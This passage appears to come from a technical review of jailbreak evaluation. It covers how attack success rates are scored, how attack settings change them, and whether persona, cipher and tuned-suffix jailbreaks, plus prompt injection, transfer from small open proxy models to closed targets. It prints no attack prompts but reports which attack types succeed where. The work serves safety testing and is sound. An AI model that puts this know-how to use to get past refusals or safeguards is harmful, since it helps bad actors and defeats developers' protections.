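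Their judge therefore checks for a refusal and also rates how specific and convincing the response is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the two ratings range from 0 to 1. A response scores zero if it refuses or if it complies but provides no useful content.

To test whether jailbreaks themselves make responses worse, the researchers tried 37 of them in settings where refusals could not affect the results. They applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its safety behaviour, and to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

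StrongREJECT rates whether an answer is convincing, which is not the same as correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness directly by getting models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

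tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only responses in which the model answers, so refusals don't affect the tax. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 94% of the school mathematics questions right. One attack that rewrites the prompt had a tax of 91%, leaving about 8% of answers correct. Other attacks, including one that fills the prompt with examples of forbidden answers, had almost no tax. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. The researchers also reworded mathematics questions to sound dangerous, which triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training. Two attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

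For most attacks, the tax was about as high on the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as on the 70-billion one. This is mildly encouraging for proxy testing, because it suggests that a small model can indicate which attacks ruin the answers. But the tax is the proportion of a model's ability that an attack removes, and a small model has less ability to begin with. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, also object that biology and mathematics questions may not represent real malicious requests. An attack that causes errors in arithmetic might still produce a usable threatening letter.

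A tester should therefore record willingness and usefulness separately. Suppose the proxy and the target each comply with 40% of prompts, but 25% of the proxy's compliant answers are useful, compared with 80% of the target's. The proxy then gives useful harmful help on 10% of prompts and the target on 32%, although the proxy's compliance rate predicted the target's exactly. A score that combines willingness and usefulness hides the reason for such a gap. One jailbreak tested by Souly and colleagues averaged 0.37 on GPT-4o and 0.02 on Llama 3.1 70B, and the averages don't show whether Llama refused more often or gave worse answers.

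The ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct can depend considerably on how the tester counts responses that are neither refusals nor answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports how two language-model judges sorted 3,150 of the model's responses, in ten languages, into safe, unsafe and invalid. In English, neither judge marked any response invalid. In Swahili, one of the judges, GPT-4o, marked 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The Swahili ASR is therefore 41% if invalid responses count as failures, 59% if the tester drops them, and 72% if they count as successes. A more capable target would presumably give fewer invalid responses in Swahili, so the way they are counted would affect its ASR less.

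### The settings of an attack

Most jailbreak methods have settings, such as the wording of a template or the number of rounds of revision, so one name can cover dozens of versions. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that researchers should report results for the whole range of versions, not just the best one. They ran 36 versions of an attack that encodes harmful requests, using 100 requests and three open models.

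| | Best version | Average of all versions | Requests that at least one version jailbroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 17% | 3% | 43% |

Mistral looks about five times as vulnerable as Llama when measured by the best version, six times by the average, and little more than twice by the last column. Which model looks more vulnerable can also depend on the method. With another attack, in which a model refines the prompt, the best version succeeded on 75% of requests to Qwen and 69% to Mistral.

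Maple and colleagues propose publishing the average and the combined coverage alongside the best result. But the average gives equal weight to settings that no sensible attacker would choose, and the coverage rises with every version the researchers add, as do any false positives from the judge. Still, a tester who has the results for each setting on both models can compare the models under the same settings.

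Changing the settings can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first found an ASR of 64% for a rewriting attack and 32% for the fictional-scenario attack. They then gave the fictional-scenario attack five responses per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. The rewriting attack's ASR fell to 16%, and the fictional-scenario attack's rose to 66%. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only 50 requests, and they did not repeat the runs or validate the graded judge, which also helped build the prompts for some attacks. But a tester who used one protocol on the proxy and the other on the target would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which attack to worry about.

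### What to hold equal

Chouldechova and colleagues accept a comparison of two ASRs only if both estimate matching quantities and do so accurately. For a proxy and a target, this means holding the following equal:

- The harmful requests, which both developers' policies should prohibit. One large study used 160 "harmful" prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and models answered between 31% and 52% of the set without any jailbreak.
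- The exact prompts and the attack's settings. If the attack adapts to each model, the prompts will differ, and the tester should then give it the same budget on both and report the result as a separate quantity.
- The number of responses per prompt, the rule for combining them, and any rule for stopping early.
- The system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), the randomness of the output and the maximum length of a response. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured ASRs change with response length.
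- The judge, including its version, instructions and cutoff, with its error rates checked on each model separately.
- The treatment of invalid responses, and of blocks by a filter, which a tester may count as refusals.

If a closed service doesn't let the tester see the system prompt or control the randomness, the tester can run the proxy under several plausible settings. If the proxy's ASR barely changes, the unknown setting probably matters little, at least on the proxy. If it ranges from 10% to 30%, a difference in settings alone could explain a 20-point gap between proxy and target.

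## A comparison of twenty open models, pair by pair

Angell and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how well one chat model predicts another. They gave the same prompts to 20 open models and compared the models two at a time. Seven of the models are from Meta's Llama 3 series, seven are Google's Gemma models and six are Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The models range from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and include Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which applies 33 known types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts. The researchers collected ten responses to each prompt from each model, about two million in all, and the benchmark's judge scored each response from 0 to 1.

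The conference version of the study, retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, has a bolder thesis. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) argue that jailbreaks transfer because different models represent text in similar ways, rather than because of quirks in safety training. A tester can use the finding about which models predict each other without accepting this explanation, which has weaker evidence behind it.

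### Strength, success and similarity

The study scores a prompt differently on the source, which plays the part of the proxy, and on the target. If a prompt's ten responses get the scores s₁ to s₁₀, then

jailbreak strength (on the source) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

jailbreak success (on the target) = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

In the main comparison, a prompt counted as a success on the target if the best of its ten responses scored at least 0.5. Strength measures how reliably a prompt works, so it can differ widely from success even on a single model. For example, a prompt with one response that scores 1 and nine that score 0 is a success, but its strength is only 0.1. Strength can therefore be a good way to rank prompts, but it is not a forecast of the success rate.

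Taking ten responses to each prompt mattered because the scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five. A single response could have put any of those prompts at either end of the scale.

The third quantity, similarity, describes a pair of models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called a representation, for every token of the prompt. Two models' lists can't be compared number by number, because they may have different lengths and nothing makes the fifth number in one correspond to the fifth in the other. But it is possible to ask whether both models place the same prompts close together. Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's representation of the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest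 representations, its nearest neighbours. Similarity is the overlap between the two models' sets of neighbour links:

similarity = links found in both models / links found in at least one

Here is a made-up case with five instructions and one neighbour each.

| Instruction | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bread recipe** | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
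| **Soup recipe** | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| **Poem about rain** | Song about the sea | Song about the sea |
| **Song about the sea** | Poem about rain | Letter to a landlord |
| **Letter to a landlord** | Poem about rain | Bread recipe |

The models share the first three links and differ on the last two, which makes seven distinct links. Their similarity is therefore 3/7, or 0.43.

The formula understates agreement because each disagreement adds two links to the denominator. With 100 neighbours per instruction, a similarity of 0.28 means that the models share about 44 of them on average, and 0.5 means about 67. Two models with unrelated representations would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, giving a similarity of about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a value above 0.5, but the plotted scale for the real pairs runs from 0.15 to 0.6, so even the least similar of these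 chat models have a good deal in common.

The instructions are deliberately harmless. With harmful requests, two models might have scored as similar merely because both refuse them, and the similarity measure would have included part of the outcome it was meant to predict.

### Results for the pairs

For each pair, the researchers used the AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking) to measure how well strength on one model predicted success on the other, then averaged the values for the two directions. The paper's total of 380 pairs includes each pair once in each direction, so there are 190 different pairs.

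No highly similar pair had a low AUROC. The AUROC varied among less similar pairs, some of which predicted each other well. The researchers could therefore take high similarity as a sign of good prediction, but they could infer little from low similarity. In a February 2026 talk about the study, Angell (2026) described the correlation as loose.

The relation was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues infer that it strengthens with scale. They may be right, but only six of the 20 models are that large: three 70-billion-parameter Llamas, two Qwens and a Gemma. These six form 15 pairs, with each model appearing in five. Four pairs are within a family (three Llama, one Qwen). If those four have both the highest similarity and the highest AUROC, which would be unsurprising, they alone could produce much of the upward trend.

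The researchers also chose the layer for the similarity measure because it predicted transfer best. This choice is reasonable for exploration, but it makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it would on new models and prompts.

The 2025 paper gives no separate result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model belongs to 19 of the 190 pairs, six with other Llamas and 13 with Gemma or Qwen models. None of the 19 is among the 15 large pairs, in which both models have at least 14 billion parameters. The tightest part of the result, which covers only those large pairs, therefore excludes every pairing of a small model with a large one, which is the kind a tester with a small proxy needs.

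In the talk, Angell also showed that pairs from different families had lower similarity than pairs from the same family. A closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic belongs to a different family from Llama, so its similarity to Llama-3-8B-Instruct is probably toward the low end, where the AUROC varied most. Based on the study, a tester can hope that the proxy ranks prompts well for such a target but can't be sure.

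Transfer also depended on the type of jailbreak. In the 2026 version, persona-style jailbreaks, which give the model a character or a social situation to act out, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request's spelling. Angell added that ciphers often failed because the model could no longer interpret the request. In one example from his talk, a model given a request with the vowels removed replied with ordinary advice on logging in to a computer remotely.

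But persona prompts don't all behave alike. One that Angell described, which casts the model as an amoral fictional character, was very strong on somewhere between three and six of the 20 models and weak on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B was among the susceptible models, and the prompt's strength on it started near 0.9. A tester using one of the resistant models as a proxy would have ranked the prompt low and badly underestimated its strength on Qwen2.5-7B, while a tester using Qwen2.5-7B would have overestimated its strength on most of the other models.

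### A good ranking with the wrong rate

None of these results is an estimate of a target's ASR, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the strength scores. It would be the same if every score doubled.

Suppose ten prompts have strengths of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 on a proxy, and only the first and third work on the target. The target's ASR is then 20%. The AUROC is the fraction of the 16 success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher proxy strength. The first prompt outscores all eight failures, and the third outscores every failure except the second prompt. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94, which is excellent.

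If the tester now counts every prompt with a strength of at least 0.5 as a success, the proxy's attack success rate is 80%, four times the target's.

A second proxy that is much harder to jailbreak might have scores exactly a tenth as high, 0.095, 0.090 and so on down to 0.010. The prompts are still in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.94, but none of them reaches 0.5, so this proxy's ASR is 0%. The two proxies have the same high AUROC but give estimates of 80% and 0% for a target whose true rate is 20%, and we can't tell from the AUROC which estimate is closer, or even that either is wrong.

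The same thing can happen with real models. The safety-trained checkpoints that Beyer and colleagues made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct had different jailbreak rates although they shared nearly all their training. Such checkpoints might rank prompts in much the same order, and they would probably represent a harmless prompt, such as a request for a bread recipe, very similarly. A member of Angell's audience raised almost this case, pointing out that a Llama model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts nearly identically and refuse very different things. Angell agreed that someone could construct counterexamples, though he replied that a correlation is more impressive when the similarity measure ignores harmful prompts. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it doesn't help someone who needs to estimate the jailbreak rate.

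Averaging the two directions also hides how well the small model predicts the large one, which is the only direction a tester can use. If the small model predicts the large one with an AUROC of 0.65 and the large one predicts the small one with 0.85, the study would record 0.75 for the pair, but the tester would get 0.65.

### When one model imitates another

A correlation between similarity and transfer doesn't show that one causes the other. Angell said in his talk that similarity might be a proxy for the real cause. To test this, the researchers changed the similarity and checked whether transfer changed too. In three pairs, each made up of models from two different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions, without using any of the other's responses to harmful ones. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent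 to sharing about 59 neighbours in 100 instead of 44. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

Transfer also rose in all three pairs. For the 10,329 fixed prompts, transfer was the average success on the imitated model of the prompts that were strong on the student. Angell called some of these gains marginal, and the largest came from the pair with the biggest models. Transfer also rose for prompts tuned on the student itself.

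In the test with fixed prompts, neither the prompts nor the imitated model changed, so each prompt worked as well on the target after the training as before, apart from randomness in the responses. The average transfer rate could rise only because a different set of prompts was now strong on the student. Say that 100 prompts are strong on the student at first, and 20 of them work on the target, for a transfer rate of 20%. If imitation makes the student resist 50 of the 80 that fail on the target and none of the 20 that work, the rate doubles to 20 out of 50, or 40%, even though the target is no easier to jailbreak.

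Similarly, Qwen2.5-7B readily answered the amoral-character prompt at first, but began to refuse it after imitating Llama 3.1 8B, which also refused. Having fewer false alarms makes a proxy better for estimation. But these figures, like other transfer rates, leave out prompts that work only on the target, so they don't show whether the student's overall ASR moved closer to the target's.

The experiment makes it more likely that similarity matters, but it can't separate the effect of similarity from those of other changes caused by imitation. A student might also pick up the other model's tone, its habit of adding warnings, or its criteria for treating a request with caution, and any of these could affect which jailbreaks work. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity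 at only one layer. When someone at the talk asked whether the student had learned its new resistance from the other model or would have gained it from any further training of this kind, Angell said he didn't think they had enough evidence to tell. One way to find out would be to have the student imitate a third model and check whether transfer to the original target rose by less.

The abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* states the result more strongly on the conference's website, where imitation "causally" increases transfer, than in an online archive, where the word is "systematically". With three pairs as evidence, "systematically" seems safer.

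### Shared flaw, shared data or stronger prompts

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw that many models share in how they represent text. If they are right, this shared flaw explains why proxies work, and a closed model that represents text much as Llama does should be vulnerable to many of the same jailbreaks, regardless of who wrote its safety policy.

Work on single models gives this some support. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted the internal pattern associated with one class of jailbreaks and used it to make a model more resistant to other classes that look quite different. This suggests that several kinds of jailbreak act on a model in a common way. For related models, *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the internals of Llama-2-7B-chat were enough to predict, about 75% of the time, whether a jailbreak would transfer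 to a model fine-tuned from it. Angell himself suspects several mechanisms. He thinks strings of odd characters may suppress the model's internal signal for refusal, while personas set its training to be helpful against its training to be harmless.

A simpler explanation for much of the transfer is that some prompts are stronger on every model. Suppose 100 persona prompts and 100 cipher prompts are tried on a source model and a target model. On the target, 60% of the personas and 2% of the ciphers work. On the source, every persona has a higher strength than every cipher, but the order within each type is random. The source's strengths then can't be used to predict which personas work on the target, only that personas work more often than ciphers, yet its AUROC is still 0.84. Any other model that ranked personas above ciphers would do as well, and so would a fixed rule to try personas first.

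The 33 jailbreak types differ greatly in how well they work, and these differences must account for part of the AUROC in many pairs. They may also be why some dissimilar models predicted each other well, but they don't readily explain why the AUROC tended to be higher in more similar pairs. It would help to compute the AUROC separately within each type of jailbreak, and to check whether the source model predicts better than the average strength of each prompt on all the other models. If an average over several open models ranks prompts for a held-out model better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct does, testers have little reason to rely on Llama alone.

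Shared training is harder to rule out. Of the 190 pairs, 57 are within a family. Models in a family often learn from the same text, and Angell noted that some learn from one another's output. Their developer probably also reuses safety examples. This shared training could give the models similar representations and also make them vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, even if the similarity doesn't cause the vulnerability. If shared safety examples are responsible, a closed model trained on different ones could fail on quite different prompts, however similar its representations of ordinary text. The imitation experiment is evidence that shared training isn't the whole explanation, because the pairs came from different families and the student was trained only on harmless answers from the other model. But it doesn't show how much of the original correlation came from models being in the same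 family. Plotting the 133 cross-family pairs on their own would be a better test of that.

Differences in ability could also matter. Some jailbreaks will fail on Qwen2.5-0.5B only because it is too small to follow them, and its representations of text are probably also less similar to those of a 70-billion-parameter model. Differences in ability would then lower both similarity and AUROC, and leaving out the small models would remove much of this effect. That could explain the tighter relation among the large models without any new principle that appears with scale.

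*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) replaced the words of a jailbreak with internal numbers tuned directly for one language model. It tested these attacks across eight models, grouped so that the lists of internal numbers within each group had the same length, and the attacks appeared to work only on the model they were made for. The paper argues that text jailbreaks transfer because every model receives the same text, whereas a pattern of internal numbers means something only to the model it came from. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, adds that attacks on internal numbers should transfer if the two models' internal geometries line up.

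This may be consistent with Angell and colleagues' findings, because their measure checks only which prompts are neighbours. Two models could score a perfect 1 while storing everything along different axes, just as two maps can show the same towns with north pointing in different directions. A pattern of numbers copied from one model to the other would then be meaningless, but a sentence could still affect both in the same way. Together, the two lines of work suggest that transfer needs a shared input and is more reliable when the models also organise that input similarly.

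The claim that transfer comes from representations instead of safety training is stronger than the evidence supports. All 20 models had been through safety training, and the study didn't vary that training while holding representations fixed. Because a model's refusals are computed from its representations, the two explanations may describe the same failure at different levels.

### Applying the result to a closed target

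All 20 models are open, so applying the results to closed models is an extrapolation. The models are also text-only and share the same general design, and the researchers tested them on single prompts, not longer conversations. The newest date from 2024.

The similarity measure can't help testers extrapolate to closed models, because it requires internal representations that closed services don't provide. A tester can calculate how similar Llama-3-8B-Instruct is to Gemma-2-27B, but not how similar it is to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Testers can therefore use this measure to choose a proxy only when the target is open, in which case they could run the jailbreaks on the target directly. Measuring similarity from responses alone would avoid the problem, but that is a different measure and would need separate evidence.

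The main test set was fixed, so every model received the same prompts, and nobody adjusted them to any one of the 20 models during the experiment. The result is therefore most relevant to a tester with a ready-made collection of jailbreaks, and less relevant to prompts tuned on the proxy, which often fail to transfer. Because the test set is public, developers can also train later models to resist its prompts. A proprietary model that had learned to refuse all 33 types would have an ASR near zero on this set but might still be vulnerable to a new type.

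One judge scored all the responses, which keeps the comparison fair but could raise the AUROC artificially. For example, if the judge tends to overrate anything written as fiction, it will overrate both models' responses to the same fictional prompts, and the models will seem to agree more than they do.

Finally, ten responses per prompt are too few to reveal rare failures. Angell said in the talk that he now considers ten "nowhere near enough". In newer work, he and his colleagues drew 10,000 responses to each undisguised request and found that some requests got a harmful answer only about once in 1,000 tries, or even once in 10,000. At one in 1,000, ten responses have about a 1% chance of including a harmful one. If a proxy fails once in 1,000 tries and a target once in 100,000, this experiment would almost always find no harmful answers from either, although the proxy would produce a hundred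 times as many in a service with millions of users.

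## Prompts tuned on one model and tried on others

In the comparison of twenty open models, every model received the same prompts, which were not adjusted to suit any one model. Testers and attackers often instead revise a prompt repeatedly, or pick it from many, to score well on a model they can download, and then try it on the model they care about. Part of a tuned prompt's success on the proxy comes from fitting the prompt to the proxy, so that success is weaker evidence about the target than an untuned prompt's would be.

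### The 2023 claim

Much of the interest in tuned prompts goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used an automated search to find strings of odd-looking text that got open models to answer harmful requests. They tuned the strings on 25 requests, using the open chat models Vicuna and, for some strings, Guanaco. Then they tried them with 388 other requests on five commercial models.

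| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct request** | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Better of two strings tuned on Vicuna** | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| **String tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco** | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| **Any of four strings** | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Strings built without any access to GPT-3.5 raised its ASR from about 2% to 87%. In the bottom row, the same four strings had an ASR of 2% on another target, so no single figure from Vicuna could have predicted both results. The results in that row also aren't directly comparable, because PaLM 2 got eight chances to respond to each prompt while the GPT and Claude models got one. The test used a list of refusal phrases to judge success, which is a further limitation.

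Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 may be a special case because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses. Research on images had shown that attacks transfer much better between a model and its imitation than between independent models. They proposed building similar imitations of other commercial models to see whether transfer to those models improved. Strings they tuned on Llama models trained on Claude's output had the highest average transfer rate, but that average covers several commercial models, so it doesn't show whether the strings worked better on Claude. A tester who uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct can't count on whatever advantage Vicuna had from imitating ChatGPT.

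### A wider test on thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They began with three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used: the smaller Vicuna alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and Vicuna and Guanaco in both sizes of each. They tuned three strings on each group using 25 harmful requests, then tested the strings on the same requests. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. Agreement between its labels and their own on a sample of 256 responses had a kappa of 0.72.

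Their measure was the rise in ASR over the bare request:

gain = ASR with the string − ASR without it (or zero, if the difference is negative)

The subtraction matters because some of the models answer many harmful requests without an added string. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, an earlier version of the study, list a rate of 32% for Koala-7B on bare requests from the same benchmark. If a string raised that to 52%, only 20 points would be due to the string. Someone estimating a target's ASR still needs the total, because a user who gets a harmful answer doesn't care whether the string was necessary.

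The mean gain was close to zero on all six models trained with preference optimization for safety: two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Google's Gemma and two versions of Starling. Results on the other models were mixed. Strings from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B, and strings tuned only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, but OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted them despite having had no such training.

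To test whether Vicuna and Guanaco were just poor sources, the researchers tuned strings on the six preference-trained models, singly and in pairs, which gave nine more source groups. None produced strings that transferred consistently. Strings tuned on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa, although the two models share a developer, design and safety policy.

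Part of this failure is due more to the search than to transfer. Two of the three strings tuned on the larger Llama 2 failed on every request there, and the average gain was 4 points, so the third string must have worked on just three of the 25 requests. Strings that barely work on the model they were tuned on are weak evidence about whether strings transfer. The test set is also small, so a string that fails on all 25 requests could still have a true success rate as high as 11%.

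Meade and colleagues tried two other automated methods, one of which produces fluent text instead of odd strings. Transfer was again inconsistent and worst on the preference-trained models.

### Why the two studies disagree

Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment and showed that the results don't contradict each other. They drew their tuning requests from the original, less varied collection, shortened the search to its original length, tested on the 388 other requests, went back to the list of refusal phrases, and reported the best of three strings. On four open models that appear in both studies, their ASRs were similar to the published ones. They found no transfer to Llama-2-7B-chat, for which the 2023 paper reports no transfer result. Strings did transfer to GPT-3.5, as Zou and colleagues had found, but transferred little to GPT-4.

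They concluded that the studies differ because theirs covers a wider range of models. This seems right, since the original method also failed on Llama 2, so the new judge and the longer search can't fully explain the difference. But the choice of summary statistic also widens the gap. If three strings have gains of 0, 0 and 60 points on some target, the mean is 20 and the best is 60. The mean is the gain to expect from a single tuned string, while the best is what matters to an attacker who can try all three.

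Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because a provider may have patched its model against published strings or added filters without telling anyone. Their firm conclusions are therefore about open models. They claim only that this kind of search seldom finds transferable strings, not that no such strings exist.

### Refusing requests and resisting tuned strings

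The contrast between the six preference-trained models and the others led the researchers to compare preference optimization with supervised fine-tuning alone.

Models with only fine-tuning often looked safe when they were not under attack. Meade and colleagues made one by training the base version of Llama 2 on the responses of Llama-2-7B-chat. Across five sets of harmful requests, the imitation answered 0.2% of bare requests and the original answered none, according to the 2024 version. Attacks worked quickly on the fine-tuned models. When the search had already produced gains of 40 points or more on them, the gain on Llama-2-7B-chat was still zero.

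A model can refuse the same direct requests as the target and still be a poor proxy for it. The imitation would have passed a check on direct requests almost perfectly, but its ASR under tuned strings would have greatly overestimated the target's.

It's less clear that preference optimization made the difference. In the study's one controlled comparison, the researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the same safety data in both ways. Tuned strings jailbroke the two versions about equally fast and equally often. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference optimization to work well. Alternatively, preference optimization may mostly have been a sign of how much effort a developer had put into safety, since human testers had also extensively attacked several of the six models.

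Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the GPT models all had preference optimization. On this evidence, a string tuned on Llama-3-8B-Instruct will probably transfer poorly to a thoroughly trained closed model, but GPT-3.5 shows that preference optimization doesn't guarantee resistance.

A later study suggests that the direction of transfer also matters. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tuned 10,000 strings on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Strings tuned on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5, which is easier to jailbreak, than strings tuned on Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. A small open proxy is often easier to jailbreak than a closed target, so a tester usually has to transfer strings in the less effective direction, from the easier model to the harder one.

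In the same data, success depended heavily on the particular string and request. Within each model, the researchers tried every string on the 99 requests they hadn't tuned it for. Similarity in meaning between the request a string was tuned for and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Adding the identities of the string and the requests raised this to between 61% and 79%. Some strings failed on the request they were tuned for but worked on others. With only three strings per source group, as in the 13-model study, one unusually good or bad string can therefore change the result a lot.

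### The best of 100 prompts

Choosing a prompt because it did well on the proxy creates an error even if the proxy is a fair stand-in on average. Suppose a tester has 100 candidate prompts, and each has a score on the proxy and a score on the target. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and assume that the scores follow a joint normal distribution (both are bell-shaped and related in a straight line) with a correlation of 0.43. Then, for any prompt,

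expected target score = 0.43 × proxy score

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The prompt that does best on the proxy therefore has an expected score of 2.5 on the proxy but only 0.43 × 2.5, or about 1.1, on the target.

If the prompts succeed 20% of the time on average on both models, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the tester's best prompt will succeed about 45% of the time on the proxy and 31% on the target. A tester who reports 45% as the estimate for the target will be 14 points too high. The error comes entirely from selecting the best prompt, because the two models are equally easy to jailbreak in this example. An average over all 100 prompts on the proxy would have correctly estimated the target's average success rate as 20%.

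These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. The prompt that works best on the proxy has about a one-in-eight chance of doing worse on the target than an average prompt.

A longer search makes the overestimate larger. The best of 10,000 such prompts would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average on the proxy and 1.7 on the target, which correspond to success rates of 59% and 37%. The overestimate grows from 14 points to 22. The prompt still improves on the target, so a longer search can be worthwhile for an attacker even though it makes the proxy's success rate less useful as an estimate.

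Testing the winning prompt on new harmful requests can show whether it fits the tuning requests too closely, but not whether it fits the proxy too closely. Meade and colleagues found that, on all four fine-tuned models they looked at most closely, the strings had a larger gain on 25 new requests from the same benchmark than on the 25 used for tuning. Yet these strings often failed on new models.

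### When more tuning lowers the correlation

The calculation above assumes that the correlation stays at 0.43 however long the search runs, so the target score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. In the run that Zou and colleagues plotted, however, the ASR on commercial models rose during the first half of the search and fell during the second, while the string's fit to the open models kept improving slightly. They interpreted this as a sign of overfitting to the source models.

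One way to understand this is to split a prompt's score on each model into a shared part, which helps on both models, and a part that depends on the quirks of that one model. If both parts vary from prompt to prompt, the correlation is

correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + quirk variance)

A correlation of 0.43 means that 43% of the variance is shared. Suppose tuning soon finds whatever works on both models, so that the surviving candidates are about equally good in that respect and the shared variance drops to a quarter of its former size. The correlation falls to 0.1075 / (0.1075 + 0.57), or about 0.16. From then on, which of two candidates scores better on the proxy depends mostly on the proxy's quirks. The search will accept a change that gains a lot from a quirk but loses a little of what works on both models, and the prompt will get worse on the target.

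In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) examined why prompts fail to transfer between two models. Lin tuned odd strings and fluent prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, then tried them on the 13-billion-parameter version. The added text drew the source model's focus away from the words that showed the request was harmful. This effect faded on the target model, which focused on those words again and refused. Lin attributes the failure to the prompts overfitting to details of the source model's weights. Both models come from the family in which Meade and colleagues found no transfer, so this explanation may not hold for pairs in which prompts do transfer.

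Overfitting could also explain some of the poor transfer in the 13-model study, where the average search was more than three times as long as in 2023. Overfitting can't be the only cause, because strings from the shorter search also failed on Llama-2-7B-chat.

### False alarms and false assurance

Prompts tuned on a proxy can cause a false alarm, because they may succeed by exploiting quirks of the proxy and so overstate the risk on the target. They can also give a safety evaluator false assurance when they fail on the proxy, because the target may have weaknesses that the proxy lacks.

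Both errors can come from the same batch of prompts. Meade and colleagues tuned fluent prompts on Vicuna-7B and found an ASR of 47% on Vicuna itself, 97% on Guanaco-7B and 0% on Llama-2-7B-chat. With Vicuna as the proxy, the estimate would have been about half the measured ASR for Guanaco and a false alarm for Llama 2. The judge was the list of refusal phrases, which tends to overcount successes, so the 97% is probably too high, but only a very large overcount would explain the gap between Guanaco and Vicuna.

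The example of 100 prompts also contains both errors. The prompt that works best on the proxy succeeds 45% of the time there and 31% of the time on the target, so reporting 45% for the target would be a false alarm. A careful tester might instead try that prompt on the target and report 31%. But one of the other 99 prompts, which the tester never tried on the target, probably succeeds there about 45% of the time, so 31% is false assurance if it is used as an estimate of the highest success rate on the target.

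When a search finds no working prompt, the result is even harder to interpret, because a better search might have found one. After the strings that Zou and colleagues generated had failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded those requests by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked. An evaluator who relied only on the automated search would have missed these successes.

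*Climbing the Hill* (2026) shows how large the gap can be on recent models. It studies prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent does something its user didn't ask for. The researchers tested several attacker models, which are language models trained to write such instructions. One, trained jointly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a frontier target, never succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, even with ten tries per case. Another, trained with a better choice of models, succeeded within ten tries in 94% of cases on Luna and 45% on Terra. The targets and tasks were the same, so an evaluator who had used only the weaker attacker would have reported a success rate of zero for systems that were quite easy to break.

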